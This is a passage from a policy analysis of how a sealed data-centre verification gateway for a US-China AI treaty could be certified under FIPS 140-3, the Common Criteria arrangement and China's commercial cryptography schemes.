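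A gateway that finished laboratory testing now might therefore wait weeks for a reviewer, whereas Intel and Amazon waited most of a year. The review itself could still be slow, since the oldest one open on 24 November had begun on 30 July. Lawlor's estimate for testing assumes level 1, but a level 4 gateway would need extensive physical tests.

To reduce the backlog, NIST also began issuing interim certificates in June 2024. These are valid for two years and go to modules submitted before January 2024. NIST says they have greatly sped up its work, although Lawlor thought they had made little difference to the timelines. atsec, another testing laboratory, argues that interim certificates offer less assurance because reviewers examined those modules less rigorously. Two gateways could therefore both be "FIPS validated" after reviews of quite different depth, so a treaty should accept only full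 certificates.

Automation could shorten the process without that sacrifice. NIST calls the current process "heavily manual" and is developing tools to check test findings automatically. It eventually wants validation to take days, according to CyberScoop. Such tools would speed up the review of test findings more than physical tests such as drilling into the module.

### Firmware changes and expired certificates

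A certificate applies to particular versions of a module's hardware and firmware. If the supplier changes the gateway's firmware, the certificate does not cover the new version until the programme revalidates it. NIST's 2025 manual has separate revalidation routes for different kinds of change, including changes that do not affect security, security-relevant updates, fixes for publicly listed vulnerabilities, and changes to the physical enclosure.

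How much retesting a changed module needs depends on the revalidation route. atsec describes the rules under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2. If the change fixed a listed vulnerability, the laboratory ran the applicable regression tests, which check that a change has broken nothing, and the programme waived its fee. The certificate kept its old expiry date. If more than 30 per cent of the security-relevant content had changed, the supplier needed what amounted to a new validation.

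Even a fast revalidation route leaves a gap between writing a patch and certifying it. Suppose researchers discover that a malformed packet makes the gateway reveal part of its signing key. The supplier might write a patch within a week, and both states might sign it, but until revalidation each data centre would have to either keep running the vulnerable firmware or install a version that isn't certified. A treaty could let both states approve an emergency patch for, say, 90 days while the laboratory retests the gateway.

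The hardware covered by one certificate can vary too. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Resources* explains that a supplier may, under certain conditions, list several hardware modules on one certificate, which saves laboratories from repeating tests on nearly identical products. The gateways in Texas and Inner Mongolia could therefore share a certificate without being physically the same, which would complicate the unit checks. The treaty specification could require a separate certificate for each hardware version.

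A certificate can also stop qualifying a module for new federal systems even if the module hasn't changed. NIST set 21 September 2026 as the last day federal agencies could choose FIPS 140-2 modules for new systems, and scheduled the remaining certificates to move to a historical list after that date. Agencies may keep historical modules in existing systems, and NIST advised them to do so until FIPS 140-3 replacements became available. Some replacements were still under review on 24 November, including two versions of the 4770 security module from IBM, which made some of the top-rated devices that Petrie and Aarne counted.

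Revocation is harsher, because agencies must then stop using the module. If a treaty relied directly on NIST's certificates, a U.S. decision could immediately change the status of every gateway in China. It could also give a host that wanted to stop reporting an excuse to switch off its gateways. The treaty would need its own rule for installed devices, and neither country's agency should be able to end a device's approval alone.

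### What a Chinese authority could use

Chinese companies already take part in the programme. In November, NIST listed modules from Alibaba Cloud and Hikvision as in government review, and hardware security modules from two Beijing companies as under laboratory test. These suppliers evidently think they can produce the required evidence and that the certificate is worth having. Their participation does not show that the Chinese government would trust the same certificate for a device that reports to the United States on Chinese data centres.

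China would have good reasons not to trust a FIPS 140-3 validation. NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce, which also administers export controls on AI chips. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security is part of the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals-intelligence agency. NIST sets the test rules, runs the accreditation programme and reviews the results, and China has no part in any of those decisions.

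The evidence behind the certificate may be more useful than the certificate. Most of it is confidential, and NIST forbids laboratories to pass its test tools to outsiders. But the supplier could share its own drawings, source code and design documents. Lawlor advises suppliers to secure access to the laboratory's reports so that they can change laboratories later. If the supplier consented and export rules allowed, a Chinese laboratory could receive the same evidence and repeat the important tests on gateways it picked itself.

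The shared ISO text would make this much easier. China has counterpart standards, GM/T 0028 for requirements and GM/T 0039 for tests. Where the two countries keep the ISO wording, their laboratories could compare findings requirement by requirement. If the American laboratory found that the gateway erased its key after drilling and the Chinese laboratory recovered part of the key, both would know which test to repeat. This kind of comparison would work best for ports, self-tests, key erasure and the enclosure.

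Less would carry over from the four annexes that NIST replaces, and the Chinese laboratory would have to start from scratch on the SM algorithms. NIST also changes individual tests and issues guidance on how to interpret them, so two laboratories could test the same requirements differently. The international standard is usually considered for revision every three years. The two states would have to agree on one edition and one set of test instructions before they could compare their results fairly.

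The programme offers a precedent for two governments examining the same reports and issuing one certificate. But Canada and the United States are close intelligence allies, and even so the programme's manual has a procedure for reports that only one of them reviews, with special provisions for controlled information. A joint American and Chinese programme would have to decide what to do when one side refuses to show the other some of the evidence for a gateway.

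## How does the Common Criteria arrangement let countries accept each other's certificates, and why is China outside it?

A FIPS 140-3 validation would assess how well the sealed gateway protects its signing key, but not whether the gateway hashes every packet. A Common Criteria evaluation could cover both. The Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, which ISO also publishes as ISO/IEC 15408. Whoever writes a specification can pick security requirements from the standard's catalogue or add their own. A specification for the gateway could therefore require it to capture all traffic as well as erase its keys.

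At least 36 countries have agreed to accept certificates based on this standard under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA). China is not known to be one of them, and the arrangement requires members to accept much less than the gateway would need.

### From a profile to a certificate

A protection profile sets the security requirements for a class of products, such as firewalls. A supplier writes a security target, which explains how one product meets a set of requirements. If the supplier claims a profile, the target has to include the profile's requirements. Otherwise, the supplier chooses the requirements itself and could leave out the packet capture, just as it could by drawing a narrow boundary under FIPS 140-3.

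The work is divided much as it is under FIPS 140-3. In Canada, for example, the supplier hires a laboratory accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories, to evaluate the product against its security target. The national certification body, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, oversees the work and publishes the result.

A profile also states what evaluators may assume about where the product will run. Under the existing profile for network devices, they have long assumed that nobody will physically attack the device and that its administrator is trustworthy. Those assumptions are fair for a company buying a router, but in a treaty the administrator works for the host state, the most likely attacker. A gateway that met this profile could therefore still be useless.

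The standard groups evaluation work into seven evaluation assurance levels, or EALs. A higher level means that the evaluators examined more evidence in more depth, not that the product has more security functions.

| Level | Some of what it adds | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Independent tests of the described functions | Basic |
| EAL2 | Outline of the design, and evidence of the supplier's own tests | Basic |
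| EAL3 | Checks on security where the supplier develops the product | Basic |
| EAL4 | Review of source code or circuit designs | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | A more rigorous description of the design | Moderate |
| EAL6 and EAL7 | Mathematical models of the security rules and, at EAL7, of the design | High |

Evaluators grade an attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it takes. A supplier can also add single components from higher levels, shown by a plus sign after the level. The most important component for the gateway is AVA_VAN.5, which requires the laboratory to look for weaknesses that a highly capable attacker could exploit. EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5 would be a reasonable target for the gateway, though a host state could be more capable than the attacker this component assumes.

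Laboratories already evaluate similar hardware to this standard. Common Criteria's *Certified Products* (2024) lists, at EAL4+ with AVA_VAN.5, security chips from STMicroelectronics and several data diodes, which let data cross a network link in only one direction.

### What the members have to accept

The arrangement covers two kinds of certificate. The first claims a collaborative protection profile, which an international technical community has written with the endorsement of the arrangement's Management Committee. Such a profile may use assurance components up to EAL4, plus flaw remediation (the supplier's procedures for handling reported flaws). The second claims no such profile, and members recognize it only up to EAL2, plus flaw remediation. If such a certificate claims EAL3 or higher, other members should treat it as EAL2.

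If the Dutch scheme certified the gateway at EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5, the United States would only have to accept the certificate as EAL2, because no collaborative profile for verification modules exists. The recognised resistance to attack would then fall from high to basic. The United States could also ignore the findings about the supplier's development site, which is checked only from EAL3, and its source code, which is checked only from EAL4.

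A collaborative profile could restore recognition of the site checks and the code review, but not of the attack resistance. Even with a profile, the limit for recognition is EAL4, which covers resistance only to attackers with "enhanced-basic" capability. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, published by Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, BSI, explains that any component above the limit is recognized only at the limit. The arrangement therefore cannot oblige any member to accept that a gateway withstands a highly capable attacker, regardless of who tested it.

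Fox-IT's hardware data diode has a Dutch certificate at EAL7+, the top of the scale, but no collaborative profile is listed for it, so under the arrangement it counts only as EAL2. Waterfall Security Solutions obtained certificates for version 2 of its WF-500 gateway from the Netherlands in March 2023 and from Singapore in May, both at EAL4+ with AVA_VAN.5. The product list gives no reason for obtaining both, but a likely one is that neither country had to recognise the other's findings at that level.

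Under the 2000 version of the arrangement, members accepted certificates up to EAL4 without a collaborative profile. The 2014 version lowered that limit. The change favoured evaluations in which a profile prescribes the tests, since two laboratories can repeat a prescribed test more easily than an open-ended attack.

National practices still differ. sec-certs' *Common Criteria* lists a June 2026 US certificate for Juniper network software at EAL1, valid for two years. French smart-card certificates from the same few weeks are at EAL4+ and EAL5+ and are valid for five years.

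### Joining, issuing and refusing

Authorizing members run schemes that issue certificates, while consuming members only promise to accept them. Every existing member must consent before a new one can join.

A country that wants to issue certificates must also show that its certification body and laboratories do comparable work. In a procedure called shadow certification, experts from existing issuers follow the candidate's evaluations and review its decisions. The Management Committee then decides whether to accept the candidate as an issuer. Poland took a little over four years to go from consuming member, in December 2018, to issuer, in February 2023, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. Ukraine joined as a consuming member in 2025 and is now working towards becoming an issuer. ICTIP, a Ukrainian state institute, sent the heads of its certification body and testing laboratory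 to the arrangement's meetings in Tokyo in April (ICTIP, 2026).

After a country is admitted as an issuer, experts from other schemes examine its certification body's procedures and some of its files about every five years. This may be the most useful part of the arrangement for a treaty, because it gives foreign officials a routine reason to look at how a country certifies products. But American and Chinese officials seem unlikely to do this for each other without a special agreement.

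Members can also refuse a certificate if accepting it would conflict with their law, or if the product would protect classified information, though in the second case they can refuse it only for that use. Either party to an AI treaty could probably classify the gateway's reports and then invoke the second exception. The arrangement creates no binding legal obligations, and a member that ignored a certificate could not be taken to court, although Onmanorama's *India assumes chair of Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB)* (2026) calls it a "foundational international treaty".

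Recognising a certificate does not oblige anyone to buy or install the product. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security tells buyers that a certificate is not an endorsement and that they should separately weigh the supplier's reputation and country of origin. A treaty would have to go further and require each state to allow certified gateways in its data centres.

### Deeper recognition in Europe

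European states have agreed to accept more of one another's certificates than the wider arrangement requires. BSI's *European recognition of Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC)/Common Criteria (CC) certificates* describes three successive agreements, the first of which took effect in March 1998 with eleven signatories. The third, SOG-IS (2010), is named after a group of senior officials on information security. Its members accept most certificates up to EAL4. They accept certificates above that level only in defined technical domains, and only from bodies that have shown they can do the work.

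One of those domains covers smart cards, and the other covers "hardware devices with security boxes", such as payment terminals that erase their keys when someone opens the case. The sealed gateway would fit easily into the second.

The European Union has since built its own scheme, the EUCC, on the Common Criteria. According to ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Certification Scheme on Common Criteria (EUCC)*, the scheme is voluntary, has two assurance levels and draws on the framework that 17 member states already used. atsec's *One year of EUCC* reports that the older national schemes in the EU lost the right to issue new certificates at the start of March 2026. atsec, a private company, now runs a certification body that can issue certificates up to AVA_VAN.4, one level below what the gateway would need.

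The following table compares what each system would require other states to accept if one member certified the gateway at EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5.

| System | What other members must accept | Recognised attacker |
|---|---|---|
| CCRA, no collaborative profile | EAL2 | Basic |
| CCRA, with a collaborative profile | The profile's components, up to EAL4 | Enhanced-basic at most |
| SOG-IS, ordinary product | EAL4 | Enhanced-basic |
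| SOG-IS, security-box domain | The whole certificate | High |
| EUCC, level "high" | The whole certificate, across the EU | High |

Political trust seems to have helped European countries accept each other's certificates at higher assurance levels. In its *Council Recommendation of 7 April 1995* (1995), the Council of the European Union tied common evaluation criteria to a single market in secure products, and most of the states involved already shared courts and trade rules. But Norway and Switzerland signed the 1998 agreement without belonging to the EU. The United States and Germany are military allies, yet the CCRA requires them to accept each other's certificates only up to the same low level as every other member's.

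Trust therefore explains only part of the difference. The European states also limited high-level recognition to a few kinds of product, for which their laboratories could agree on attack methods and compare results. The United States and China could do the same by agreeing to recognise AVA_VAN.5 only for verification modules. This would require much less trust than an agreement that covered every firewall and database, but there is no precedent for rivals doing even this much.

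### Membership in late 2026

On 24 September 2026, Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA* listed 18 authorizing members, which issue certificates, and 18 consuming members, which only accept them. The authorizing members included the United States, India, Japan, South Korea, France and Germany. Britain was listed only as a consuming member. It stopped issuing certificates in 2019 because it thought evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant and saw little demand for it. Neither China nor Russia was listed in either group.

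Five days later the arrangement held its annual signing event in Rome, according to the conference programme, ICCC's *Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) New Member Signing Ceremony (P10e)*. The programme names no country, and there seems to be no public report of who signed, so the total may now be higher than 36. But a ceremony can come well after admission, so any signatories may already have been counted. The arrangement announced Ukraine's membership in June 2025, for example, and Interfax-Ukraine later reported a ceremony for it at that year's conference in South Korea. It is very unlikely that China joined in Rome without anyone reporting it, but the September list predates the event and so cannot rule that out.

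States evidently do not need good relations to accept low-level certificates for commercial products. Pakistan has promised to recognise certificates issued by India. Cyprus accepts certificates from Turkey, which does not recognise the Cypriot government. Malaysia and Israel are both members, although they have no diplomatic relations. But only one state in each pair issues certificates, so no pair has had to rely on each other's certification bodies, as the United States and China would.

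### Why China is outside

Neither China nor the arrangement appears to have published a reason for China's absence or any record of a Chinese application. The explanations here are inferences from the rules and from what each side would gain or lose if China joined.

The existing members have reasons to be wary of admitting China. Several of the agencies behind the arrangement work in defence or intelligence. The founding text, Common Criteria (2000), names Australia's Defence Signals Directorate and Canada's Communications Security Establishment among the participants. The American member is part of the Department of Defense and has its address at Fort Meade, where the National Security Agency is based. An evaluation laboratory may read a supplier's source code and learn of weaknesses before anyone has fixed them. These agencies would probably worry that a Chinese laboratory would pass such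 findings to Chinese intelligence, and any one of them could persuade its government to block China's admission.

China could have the same worry about them. As a member, it would be expected to accept certificates from schemes run by foreign security agencies, for products it can now insist on testing itself. If it wanted to issue certificates, it would also have to let foreign experts inspect its certification body and follow evaluations in its laboratories.

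Chinese companies would gain little if China joined, because they can already get certificates from member countries. Spain has certified Huawei storage software at EAL3+, and the Netherlands has certified a Huawei database at EAL4+ and a firewall from Hillstone, another Chinese supplier, at EAL4. The United States has to recognise these certificates within the usual limits, as it would for a German product.

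This lack of benefit looks like the better-supported explanation, since the certificates are public. A veto would matter only if China applied, and the fact that so many rivals are members suggests that political hostility does not always lead to a veto.

China uses the Common Criteria standard, ISO/IEC 15408, and has its own national version, GB/T 18336. CCUF's *Who recognizes CC certificates?*, from a forum for people who work with the Common Criteria, notes that countries outside the arrangement, including China, may use the standard. A Chinese laboratory could evaluate the gateway at EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5 and describe its findings in terms that a German evaluator would understand. But using the standard does not oblige Germany or the United States to accept the result. The arrangement adds the expectation that members will accept each other's certificates, along with the admission tests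 and regular checks meant to justify it.

### A profile for verification modules

A technical community could write a collaborative profile for modules under the existing rules. The closest precedent is the profile for dedicated security components, which store and manage keys. A first document on capabilities and threats went out for comment in December 2016, and version 1.0 was published in September 2020. Drafts of version 2.0 appeared in 2024, but no final text had been announced on the Common Criteria portal by the end of 2025. A module profile could reuse much of this material for the gateway's signing key, but it would need new requirements for packet capture, fixed release schedules and a host that attacks its own equipment.

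Chinese engineers could contribute without waiting for their government to join, because technical communities publish drafts for open comment, several of them on GitHub, but China would have no vote on whether to endorse the profile. Each member decides for itself whether to endorse a profile. When Canada endorsed version 4.0 of the network-device profile in January 2026, it strongly recommended that devices not keep all their local audit records in memory that loses its contents without power. That would be sensible advice for a gateway, but if each treaty party added its own advice, the two sides would soon be testing against different specifications.

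Cryptographic algorithms would cause trouble too. The draft revision of the disk-encryption profiles adds material to match CNSA 2.0, the National Security Agency's list of algorithms for sensitive government systems. The standard allows a profile to require China's SM algorithms as well, but somebody would have to propose them, and the members' certification bodies would have to agree to evaluate them.

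The two states would probably do better to write and own the profile themselves. They could adopt one fixed edition of the ISO text, require AVA_VAN.5, and promise in the treaty to accept each other's certificates at that level. Fixing the edition matters because the Common Criteria changed in November 2022, and almost three years later Canada was still extending the deadline for older profiles whose replacements were late. This route would not need the Management Committee's approval or China's accession, but it would lose the arrangement's peer checks, so the treaty would have to provide its own.

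If China joined as a consuming member, it would agree to recognise an American certificate for the gateway, but the United States would have no Chinese certificate to recognise. If China became an issuer, each country would recognise the other's certificates, and foreign experts would regularly examine the Chinese certification body. China would also gain a say over profiles. These changes would benefit a treaty, but Poland's experience suggests they could take four years or more.

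If China joined the arrangement, its limit on attack resistance and its exception for classified uses would still apply. The two countries would still have to agree on which algorithms to use and check that a gateway delivered to Texas matches the design a laboratory examined in Beijing.

Joining the arrangement would not solve the problem of patches either. Between May and October 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published four bulletins about weaknesses in one certified version of Citrix's NetScaler, a product that manages network traffic. In the October bulletin, it told users to install a newer version and noted that this version was not certified. A single scheme can also end a product's certified status. Canada did this in 2023, when it withdrew a certificate for some isolator devices after a technical decision about which uses the relevant profile covered. If China joined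 as an issuer, it could do the same to any gateway it had certified, so the treaty would still need its own rule for installed devices.

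## How does China certify security hardware, and who could rely on its certificates?

China's nearest equivalent to a FIPS 140-3 validation for the sealed gateway would be a commercial cryptography product certificate. "Commercial" means the cryptography protects information other than state secrets. Certification requires testing samples of the product, as FIPS 140-3 does, and also a factory inspection. A certificate could help convince Beijing that a gateway in Texas is sound, but Washington would have much less reason to accept one for a gateway in Inner Mongolia, because Chinese agencies approve the laboratories, write the test rules and review the algorithms.

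Four other schemes could matter to a company that wants to sell or install modules in China.

| Scheme | Who runs it | What it examines | Compulsory? | Who applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial cryptography certification | The market regulator and the State Cryptography Administration, through licensed bodies | Cryptographic products and the factories that make them | Only for certain products and users | Makers of products in the scheme's catalogue |
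| Evaluation against GB/T 18336 | State evaluation and certification centres | A product's security functions and design | Generally not | Suppliers that want an assurance level |
| Critical network equipment and specialised security products | Several ministries keep the list, and qualified bodies do the testing | Listed network and security products | Yes, before sale | Suppliers of listed products |
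| CCC safety mark | The market regulator, through licensed bodies | General product safety | Yes, for listed products | Makers and importers of listed products |
| "Secure and reliable" (Anke) assessment | Two state evaluation centres | Processors, AI chips, operating systems, databases and their developers | No, but state buyers use the results | Developers that choose to apply |

An evaluation against GB/T 18336, China's version of the Common Criteria, could cover the packet capture. The CCC mark concerns matters such as electrical safety, so a treaty party would learn almost nothing from it, but a supplier can't ignore it. When Shanghai's market regulator (2025) inspected certification bodies and certified companies, it looked for firms selling products that lacked a required CCC mark.

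### Is cryptographic certification voluntary?

Descriptions of the commercial cryptography scheme conflict on whether certification is mandatory. On a single page, SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, describes the scheme's third catalogue (March 2025) as an expansion of mandatory certification and further down calls the scheme voluntary.

Chinese law makes certification of cryptographic products voluntary by default. Makers once needed the State Cryptography Administration's approval for each model, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. The Cryptography Law ended that requirement when it took effect in January 2020. Article 25 encourages companies to seek certification voluntarily, according to the English text in China Daily's *Cryptography Law of the People's Republic of China* (2019).

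Much of the confusion probably arises because there are two catalogues. The commercial cryptography catalogue lists products that makers can choose to have certified. Article 26 of the law refers to a different catalogue, for critical network equipment and specialised security products. If the authorities add a cryptographic product to that second catalogue because it affects national security or the public interest, nobody may sell it until it has passed testing and certification. If a company sells it before then, the authorities can confiscate the goods and the earnings, and fine the company up to three times those earnings.

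Some users must also buy certified products, even where the maker had no duty to certify them. The State Council's revised regulations on commercial cryptography, *商用密码管理条例* (2023), put this duty on operators of critical information infrastructure who are legally required to use cryptography. The State Cryptography Administration's detailed rules for these operators, *关键信息基础设施商用密码使用管理规定* (2025), took effect in August 2025. An operator that uses uncertified products and refuses to correct the problem faces a fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan, and the manager responsible can also be fined.

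Whether the gateway in Inner Mongolia would need a certificate therefore depends partly on who owns the building. If the authorities had designated the data centre as critical infrastructure, its operator would need a certified gateway whose algorithms the State Cryptography Administration had reviewed. The whole site would also have to pass a cryptography assessment before opening and every year after that. A private data centre without that designation might face none of these duties, although its customers could still insist on certified products, as banks do, according to SESEC.

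China could accept a gateway's certificate and still block its installation. If a critical-infrastructure operator wants to buy a network product that might affect national security, the product must also pass a security review led by China's cyberspace regulator. A device that reports to the United States on a Chinese data centre would be an obvious candidate for this review. An operator that skips the review can be fined up to ten times the purchase price. A treaty would therefore have to settle the outcome of the review in advance.

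China could also take the gateway out of the scheme by classifying the gateway's records as state secrets. Chinese law reserves separate categories of cryptography for state secrets and treats that cryptography itself as secret, so a foreign laboratory would be very unlikely to be allowed to examine it.

### From a sample to a certificate

The certification rules of May 2020, *Rules for the Certification of Commercial Cryptographic Products* (*商用密码产品认证规则* (2020)), have three stages, called type testing, initial factory inspection and follow-up supervision. For the sealed gateway, they would work roughly like this:

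1. The supplier gives a licensed certification body its technical documents and evidence that it can manufacture the gateway consistently and securely.
2. The certification body decides how many samples it needs, which tests apply and which laboratory will run them. The supplier normally sends the samples and promises that they match its production units, but the certification body can take them from the production line if it sees a need.
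3. Inspectors visit the factory to check its capacity, quality control and security, and whether it can keep making the same product. Two Chinese standards, GM/T 0065 and GM/T 0066, guide the visit.
4. The certification body weighs the test report and the inspection together and decides whether to issue a certificate.
5. It continues to supervise the factory while the certificate is valid, usually through inspections, which may be unannounced. It can also test units taken from the factory or bought on the market.

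A certificate lasts five years, like most FIPS 140-3 certificates, and a supplier can renew it by passing a follow-up check. If the supplier changes the gateway, it must apply for approval, and the certification body decides whether the new version needs more tests or another inspection. The rules have no separate route for urgent security patches, though each certification body writes its own detailed procedures and time limits.

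The inspections check whether a factory is building the certified design, which FIPS 140-3 largely does not. If a Chinese inspector bought a gateway on the market and found an extra chip inside, the certification body could suspend or withdraw the certificate. But sampling is optional, and a company that already makes certified products can have the initial inspection reduced or waived for a new one. A treaty that borrowed this procedure would need to require random sampling and remove the waiver. It would also need to let American observers take part, since an inspection of a Chinese factory by a Chinese body alone would do little to reassure the United States.

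A factory in Texas would pose the reverse difficulty, because Chinese inspectors would need access to it. CCC factory audits in the United States were halted in 2026, which suggests that a treaty should explicitly guarantee such visits.

### What the catalogue covers

The first catalogue, *商用密码产品认证目录（第一批）* (2020), included gateways for virtual private networks and cryptographic cards that plug into a computer's expansion slot. SESEC counts 22 product types in that catalogue and six more in the second, of 2022. The third, which took effect on 19 March 2025 and seems to be the latest, added four:

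- key-management systems that use SM9, an algorithm that derives a user's public key from an identity such as an email address
- cryptographic modules for industrial controllers
- modules for DTLCP, a protocol for protecting short network messages
- modules for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login

None of the types described here covers a device that records all traffic leaving a data centre. A small processor in an expansion slot might qualify as a cryptographic card. The sealed gateway looks like a virtual private network gateway from outside, but it hashes traffic that it has not encrypted. Its supplier might therefore seek a certificate only for the part that stores the signing key. The packet capture would then go untested, which is the same problem that a narrow boundary creates under FIPS 140-3.

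The market regulator and the State Cryptography Administration could fix this by adding verification modules to the catalogue and naming a standard for them. They have already extended the catalogue twice. A treaty specification could work alongside existing standards, as in the first catalogue, where a virtual private network gateway has to meet both a standard for its function and GM/T 0028, the general standard for cryptographic modules. A verification module that already meets GM/T 0028 would need a second standard covering packet capture.

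### How far GM/T 0028 matches the ISO text

The original GM/T 0028 closely follows the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 19790, with four security levels and 11 areas of requirements. GM/T 0039 sets out the tests for meeting those requirements, as ISO/IEC 24759 does for ISO/IEC 19790.

The clearest difference is in the cryptography. SESEC's list of standards for the third catalogue includes China's SM algorithms and its ZUC cipher, whereas an American laboratory would look for NIST-approved algorithms.

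The Chinese and American programmes also test random numbers differently. The Chinese catalogue refers to GM/T 0005, which sets statistical tests for the numbers a device produces, and GM/T 0062, which sets out random-number testing for cryptographic products. NIST's programme concentrates on the entropy source, which supplies the unpredictable bits. Statistical tests can catch a generator that produces too many ones, but they can't rule out a secret formula whose output only looks random. An engineer who knew the formula could predict the gateway's keys. The treaty's tests should therefore include both the Chinese statistical tests and an examination of the entropy source.

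The two ISO standards have no equivalent of the factory requirements in GM/T 0065 and GM/T 0066. These requirements are part of the certification scheme rather than requirements for the module itself, so an American laboratory could not satisfy them by repeating the tests in GM/T 0039.

The Chinese tests can also change, because under the 2023 regulations the State Cryptography Administration writes and publishes the technical specifications and rules for testing. NIST has a similar power.

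### Who stands behind the certificate

The State Cryptography Administration approves every laboratory whose cryptographic test results are meant to serve as proof. The market regulator licenses certifiers, but must consult the Administration first. The regulations require laboratories and certifiers to be independent and impartial, and a laboratory that issues false results can lose its approval. But the regulations also place commercial cryptography under the leadership of the Communist Party and require laboratories to report regularly to the Administration.

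An American official would probably distrust the certificate for this reason, much as a Chinese official might distrust NIST's ties to the Department of Commerce. Neither arrangement is evidence that a laboratory has falsified a result. But when a module monitors the host state, the verifying state has to consider what a laboratory might do under pressure from its own government, and the Chinese scheme has no outside party that could notice if it gave in.

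The State Cryptography Administration's *商用密码检测机构管理办法* (2023) requires a laboratory seeking approval to have existed for at least two years, to have worked in security testing for at least one, and to have suitable staff and equipment. Foreign-invested companies may apply if they also comply with China's foreign-investment laws, so a treaty laboratory in Beijing with American investors is conceivable under the existing rules. It would still need the Chinese government's approval, which the government could revoke.

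### Taking a gateway across the border

A certificate does not determine whether a gateway may enter or leave China. The 2023 regulations require an import licence for listed cryptography that affects national security or the public interest and can encrypt data. A gateway that only hashes and signs data might not need a licence, because neither operation hides the data. It could need one if it encrypted its reports to the verifying state.

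Export control covers more products, because the regulations don't limit it to those that encrypt. A Chinese company shipping gateways to Texas might have to give the Ministry of Commerce a technical description, the contract, and proof of who will use the product and for what. A decision normally takes up to 45 working days. But if the export would have a major effect on national security or foreign policy, the application goes to the State Council (China's central government), with no time limit. A module treaty would plainly affect foreign policy, so China could delay a certified product without finding anything wrong with it. The treaty could prevent such delays by committing both states to license certified modules within a fixed time.

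### What happens to the source code

Foreign companies have long worried that Chinese certification would force them to reveal how their products work. In 2008 China announced compulsory certification for 13 kinds of security product, including firewalls and smart-card software. The United States, the European Union and Japan objected, partly because suppliers might have to hand over source code. China then postponed the scheme until May 2010 and limited it to products bought by the government.

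Article 31 of the Cryptography Law now forbids cryptography officials and other relevant departments to demand source code or similar proprietary information from companies or from testing and certification bodies. The 2023 regulations repeat the ban and apply it explicitly to companies that research, make, sell, import or export cryptography. Laboratories must keep commercial secrets, and those that leak them can lose their approval in serious cases.

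The ban on demanding source code applies to officials and doesn't stop a laboratory from asking to see the code as part of a test. For the gateway, a laboratory would have to read the code to find every copy of the signing key. Officials may also enter premises where companies work with commercial cryptography and copy contracts, accounts and other relevant records. They may not demand source code during these visits, but a foreign supplier would have little means of checking whether they respected that limit.

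A laboratory also learns things more sensitive than source code. If the gateway's firmware were public, as OpenTitan's is, nobody would gain much by seizing a copy. An unpublished method for drilling through the enclosure would be much more useful to a host that wanted to cheat. The law's general duties of confidentiality might cover that method, but the ban on demanding source code was written to protect suppliers' intellectual property. China's vulnerability-reporting rules create a separate risk that such findings could reach the state. A treaty would need its own rule on who may see the details of a successful attack and when.

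Both governments would want to examine the gateway's code themselves in any case. Article 31 does not prevent a supplier from disclosing the code voluntarily, so the treaty could make disclosure to both states a condition of taking part and let suppliers decide whether to accept it.

### The Anke list and control of core technology

On 26 May 2026, China put AI chips on its list of "secure and reliable" products for the first time. The National Secrecy Science and Technology Evaluation Centre and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Centre publish the list. The nine AI chips listed are all Chinese and all at Level I. Two are from Huawei, two are from Alibaba's chip unit, and Biren, Hygon, Iluvatar CoreX, MetaX and Moore Threads have one each.

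Developers apply voluntarily during two periods a year, and an assessment should normally take no more than 90 working days, according to United Daily News's *大陸9款國產AI晶片通過安全測評 寒武紀未在列*. Results are valid for three years. Cambricon, one of China's best-known AI chip companies, was missing from the list, but that doesn't mean its chips failed. Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list* cites an anonymous source who said companies can choose whether to submit their products. The article also describes the list as a de facto purchasing catalogue for government agencies and central state-owned companies that are replacing Western technology.

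Anke assesses the developer as well as the product. Version 3.0 of its guide covers core technology, security and the developer's capacity for sustained development, as United Daily News's *AI晶片納入陸認證體系* reports. The assessment follows the product from design and manufacture through supply to after-sales support. This breadth matters to a buyer that fears American sanctions, because a chip that resists every known attack can still be a poor choice if a foreign company controls the design and can stop supplying it.

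That criterion is a problem for a treaty module. An American-built gateway would presumably do badly on control of core technology, however secure it was. A gateway designed jointly by American and Chinese engineers might do little better, since neither side would control all of it, but that shared control is what would make it useful to a treaty. The United States might take a high Anke rating as a warning, because it would mean that a Chinese developer firmly controlled the device's design, manufacture and maintenance.

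An open specification would ease the conflict. A Chinese company could design its own gateway to the published requirements, keep control of the technology and seek an Anke rating if its customers wanted one. An American company could build a different gateway to the same specification. Each company would still have to convince the other country's government. Pairing a processor from each bloc, as Aarne and Petrie propose, might also help if the Chinese processor could be assessed separately.

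Anke does not currently assess verification modules, so a gateway could be installed in a private Chinese data centre without an Anke rating, and a treaty has no obvious need for one. However, state-owned operators might treat an unlisted gateway as unsuitable, even if the treaty allowed it.

### Chinese laboratories in an international scheme

Some Chinese laboratories already work for a foreign certification system. GlobalPlatform, an international industry body, writes standards for secure chips and certifies products against them. It accredits laboratories to test trusted execution environments, the protected areas of a processor that run sensitive code apart from the main operating system. One letter accredited a UnionPay-linked card-testing company in Beijing until 1 July 2026 (GlobalPlatform, 2025). Another accredits DPLS Lab, also in Beijing, until 4 April 2027, with no restrictions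 (GlobalPlatform).

Neither letter covers SESIP, GlobalPlatform's method for evaluating the security of chips and other components in connected devices. SESIP would be the more relevant of the two for a verification module, because it applies to hardware components more generally. China.com's *出海合规* (2026), a promotional article, claims that DPLS Lab holds a SESIP licence for levels 2 to 4. GlobalPlatform's letter does not support that claim, and its member page for the laboratory describes work on payment chips, trusted execution environments and connected devices. Security Buyer's *GlobalPlatform to support SESIP IoT evaluation standard*, an earlier, undated article, named five licensed laboratories, none of them a Chinese company. TrustCB, a certification body that runs its own SESIP scheme, licenses a laboratory in Taipei for the lower levels. A mainland laboratory may well have gained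 a SESIP licence since the Security Buyer article appeared, but the promotional article is the only source for this.

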